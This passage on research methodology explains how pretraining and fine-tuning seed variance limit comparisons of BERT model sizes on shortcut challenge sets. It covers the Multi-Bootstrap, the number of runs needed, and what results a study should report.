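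For example, Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT-large runs on the negation set had a standard deviation of 1.55 points, all from fine-tuning. They used the version of the test built from the mismatched half of MNLI, whose genres are absent from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports an F statistic of 18.21 for that version, which implies that the pretraining variance is 0.86 times the fine-tuning variance (compared with 0.93 for the matched version). Multiplying 1.55 by √0.86 gives a pretraining standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the other size varies equally, the standard error of the gap can't fall below √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points.

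With one checkpoint per size, more fine-tuning runs cannot bring the standard error of the accuracy gap below 2.0 points. The true gap would have to be about 6 points (2.8 × 2.0) for the comparison to have 80% power, so no number of runs would reliably establish that size itself improves accuracy by 3 points.

The floor depends on several assumptions. It combines fine-tuning variation from Google's checkpoint with a ratio from five other checkpoints, and the two studies used different training data. The ratio is also very uncertain. BERT-base probably varies less than BERT-large on this test. If BERT-base's pretraining variation is smaller by the same proportion as its fine-tuning variation, the floor is about 1.6 points instead of 2.0.

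Other evidence also suggests that pretraining variation depends on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models pretrained with different seeds. The models grew apart early in pretraining, then the larger ones became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Differences in next-word probabilities don't translate directly into differences in accuracy on a challenge set, but this finding is a reason to estimate the variation separately for each size.

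Keeping the data order fixed doesn't eliminate the variation between runs either. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, and their benchmark accuracy still varied substantially.

Twenty fine-tuning runs per size are best spread over as many checkpoints as possible. The table uses the estimates for BERT-large on negation and assumes that both sizes vary equally.

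| Checkpoints per size | Runs per checkpoint | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.7 |

By the same estimates, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes eight checkpoints per size with one run each, or five with four runs each. Correcting for small samples adds one or two checkpoints per size. Eight single runs take less compute if the checkpoints already exist, as they do for BERT in the work of Zhong and colleagues. If someone has to pretrain the checkpoints, five with several runs each will take less.

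*Underspecification Presents Challenges* also shows how the pretraining seed can affect rankings. D'Amour and colleagues scored their five BERT-large checkpoints on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. The overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. Those six included two sizes of BERT and three of GPT-2. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress-test result describes one checkpoint, and that claims about architectures need several seeds.

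### The Multi-Bootstrap

The formulas above assume roughly bell-shaped scores and ignore variation from the choice of test examples. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with the MultiBERTs, does not assume bell-shaped scores and accounts for that variation. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from a study's existing results.

To compare two sizes, a researcher starts with a table for each size. Each row is a test example, each column is a pretrained checkpoint, and each cell records whether the model was right. If a checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, the cell holds their average. The procedure is then:

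1. Draw a new set of checkpoints for the small model at random, with replacement. With five checkpoints, one draw might be 2, 2, 3, 5 and 1.
2. Do the same, separately, for the large model.
3. Draw a new set of test examples with replacement, and use the same set for both sizes.
4. Calculate each size's mean accuracy on the drawn checkpoints and examples, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat all this 1,000 times or more.

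The standard deviation of the resulting gaps estimates the standard error. If the claim is that the larger model is better, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap is negative.

Size comparisons are unpaired, which is why steps 1 and 2 are separate. A paired design compares the same checkpoint before and after a change, which cancels out much of the random variation from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues did this with five models, each saved after one million and two million pretraining steps. Mean MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and five pairs were enough to establish the gain (p < 0.001). The resampled scores for the two stages overlapped heavily, but nearly every resampled difference was positive.

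BERT-base and BERT-large have different numbers of weights, so they can't share a checkpoint, and giving them the same seed number doesn't make their random variation comparable. The unpaired version therefore assumes that their pretraining errors are unrelated, and a size comparison needs more checkpoints than a paired study with the same gap.

Sellam and colleagues' unpaired example uses their gender-bias test. They had reduced bias by continuing to pretrain the 25 MultiBERTs on text with swapped pronouns. They then pretrained 25 new models on such text from the start. Average bias was 0.192 in the new models, against 0.256 in the others. The p-value depended on which sources of chance they counted:

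| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only (60 occupations) | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Someone who accounted only for variation across seeds would have reported a clear improvement. When variation across occupations is also included, the data are compatible with no improvement. This comparison had enough checkpoints, with 25 per method, but too few occupations, with 60.

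The Multi-Bootstrap can't make up for having too few checkpoints. With one checkpoint per size, every draw contains that same checkpoint, so the estimated pretraining variation is zero. With five per size, the part of the standard error that comes from checkpoints is about 11% too small on average. On HANS, step 3 should draw whole templates, because examples from the same template are very similar.

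### A few runs measure the spread poorly

Every calculation so far needs a value for σ, and small studies estimate it badly. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value lies within these multiples of the estimate with 95% confidence:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The number of runs a study needs grows with σ², so an error in estimating σ causes a larger percentage error in the number of runs. If a pilot study of five runs gives a standard deviation of 12, the estimate for a 10-point gap is 23 runs, but the number actually needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 190.

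In 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models on several versions of their Greek data and interpreted the differences in accuracy. They then measured the noise floor, which is how much accuracy varies when only the seed changes. It was 7.7 points over three runs, large enough to undermine five conclusions they had already written down. They now recommend measuring the noise floor before testing anything else.

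The 95% interval for their standard deviation of 4.4 points extends from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming 4.4 was correct, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. One effect of 6.9 points held up because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of two.

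Pooling can give a better estimate without many repeats of any one model. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests 16 training configurations, with five runs of one and two runs of each of the others. If s² is the variance of the five runs and d is the difference within a pair, the pooled estimate is

σ² ≈ (4s² + ½ Σd²) / 19

The five runs contribute four independent comparisons and the 15 pairs contribute one each, so the noise estimate is about as precise as one from 20 runs of a single configuration. The study's first estimate, inferred from the measured effects without repeated runs, was almost three times as large.

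Pooling assumes that all configurations vary equally. This is a poor assumption across model sizes on the negation set, where the large models' standard deviations are two to six times those of the base models. A study using that set should pool only among models of the same size.

A standard deviation estimated from only two runs is almost useless by itself. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares each gain from extra training data with twice the standard deviation between seeds. A gain of 2.2 points counted as larger than the noise under this rule because the standard deviation from two runs was 0.73. But the 95% interval for a standard deviation from two runs extends to about 32 times the estimate.

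### Ranges, averages and best runs

Many papers report the lowest and highest scores, which show what can happen, but the range between them widens as runs are added. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected range is 20 points for three runs, 28 for five, 37 for ten and 60 for 100. Even if BERT and RoBERTa varied equally, the expected range for 30 runs of RoBERTa would be about 19% narrower than for 100 runs of BERT, making RoBERTa look steadier. The standard deviation does not grow this way as runs are added.

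The mean is also a poor summary when runs fall into separate groups. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports such a case for Llama-2 fine-tuned with 40% of the training labels flipped. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed entirely.

In such cases, a study can compare the share of runs that succeed. For true shares of p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per size is roughly

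n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 20% success rate from a 50% one takes about 36 runs at each model size. With only a few runs, researchers may not see that some runs succeed and others fail. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failures 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Reporting only the best run inflates a model's score, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. BERT-base averages 28% on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap examples. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected best score is about 42% for five runs and 50% for 20. If someone tries 20 seeds for a large model and one for a small model, the large model will appear to lead by about 22 points on average even if size makes no difference.

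*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports an apparent benefit from more training data that disappeared with new seeds. With the original seed, the model's error score fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. When three new seeds were run at each of four training-set sizes, the average scores for each size were between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item in 1,000. The original run with 2,600 examples had the lowest error of all 16 runs, but the new runs at that size were no better than those with fewer examples.

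Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied a fairer way to report best scores. From B completed runs, they estimate what the best would have been with a smaller number, n. If X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score, one estimate is

Σ X₍ᵢ₎ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

For the five scores 20, 24, 28, 32 and 46, this formula estimates that the best of two runs would average 34.8, while the best of all five is 46. The method was designed for trying different training settings, but it works equally well for seeds. The formula slightly underestimates the true value, but in simulations it was closer on average than an unbiased alternative. In a test with two real models, it led to choosing the worse one less often than the alternative did.

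The expected best score measures how good a model someone can expect to get by training several and keeping the best. The mean score is more relevant to a claim that larger models rely less on shortcuts. Either way, each size should get the same number of attempts, including attempts to find good training settings.

### Measures beyond the standard deviation

If one model is right only on the first half of a test and another only on the second half, both score 50% and the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Du and Nguyen (2023) use this case in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* to argue that the standard deviation is too narrow a measure, and they compare it with six others.

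Three of these measures compare the runs' predictions. One is Fleiss' kappa, which Diender also used. Pairwise disagreement is the share of examples on which two runs choose different labels, averaged over all pairs of runs. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the runs assign to each label, so it can detect differences in confidence between runs that choose the same label. The other three measures compare the networks' internal vectors.

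Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on three small datasets. On MRPC, the paraphrase dataset, they compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT with four methods meant to stabilise it. Mixout had the lowest standard deviation of these, at 0.7 points against 1.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. But its runs disagreed on 8.8% of examples, barely less than the 9.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and it also ranked second from last for stability on the other prediction measures.

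The measures agreed more when models were less stable. Du and Nguyen therefore recommend using several, especially when a model looks stable on one of them. If compute is limited, they suggest one measure of predictions and one of internal vectors. They advise against the vector measure SVCCA because it did not distinguish successful from failed runs in the lower layers.

For a claim about shortcuts, the standard deviation on the challenge set is still the most direct measure, because it determines the uncertainty of the gap. Pairwise disagreement is also useful and easy to compute, since it needs only the saved predictions. For example, it can distinguish a small model whose runs all make the same mistakes from a large model whose runs make different ones, even if both models' accuracy is equally steady across runs.

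### What to report

A study that compares sizes on a shortcut test should give readers enough to judge the gap and to reuse the data:

- The number of pretrained checkpoints per size and the number of fine-tuning runs from each. A total of "20 runs" could mean either 20 checkpoints or one.
- What the seed changed, and which training settings and software the runs used.
- Every run's score on both the challenge set and ordinary data, including failed runs, with the rule for excluding any of them.
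- The mean and standard deviation for each size, and a confidence interval for the gap itself. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is significant.
- Results for each HANS category, with the heuristic-consistent half alongside the inconsistent half.
- How the researchers chose checkpoints and training settings, and whether they looked at the challenge set when doing so.
- The independent and covariance parts of the variance, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, or at least the pairwise disagreement.
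- Each run's prediction for each example, which lets others apply the Multi-Bootstrap or combine the runs with new ones.

Studies that test many categories should also report how many they tested. At the 5% level, testing all 30 HANS subcases would produce one or two significant gaps on average even if size had no effect.

### When a few runs are enough

Detecting a large gap doesn't take dozens of runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares a new network design with three others, using three pretraining seeds for each. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a mean is wide, extending 4.30 standard errors to each side. The new design's lower loss was still statistically significant against all three, with p-values below 0.005, because the gaps were large compared with the variation between seeds.

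Some size comparisons are clear after only a few runs. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned each size three times with the standard program, and BERT-large beat BERT-base on HANS by 18 points, or more than 14 standard errors. More fine-tuning runs would add almost nothing to the comparison of those two checkpoints.

A sensible plan is to start with three to five runs per size and use their spread to decide how many more are needed. Researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance, because if they test after every new run and stop as soon as the gap is significant, they will find false gaps more than 5% of the time. When the first few runs already show a large gap, the remaining runs are better started from other pretrained checkpoints of the same sizes.
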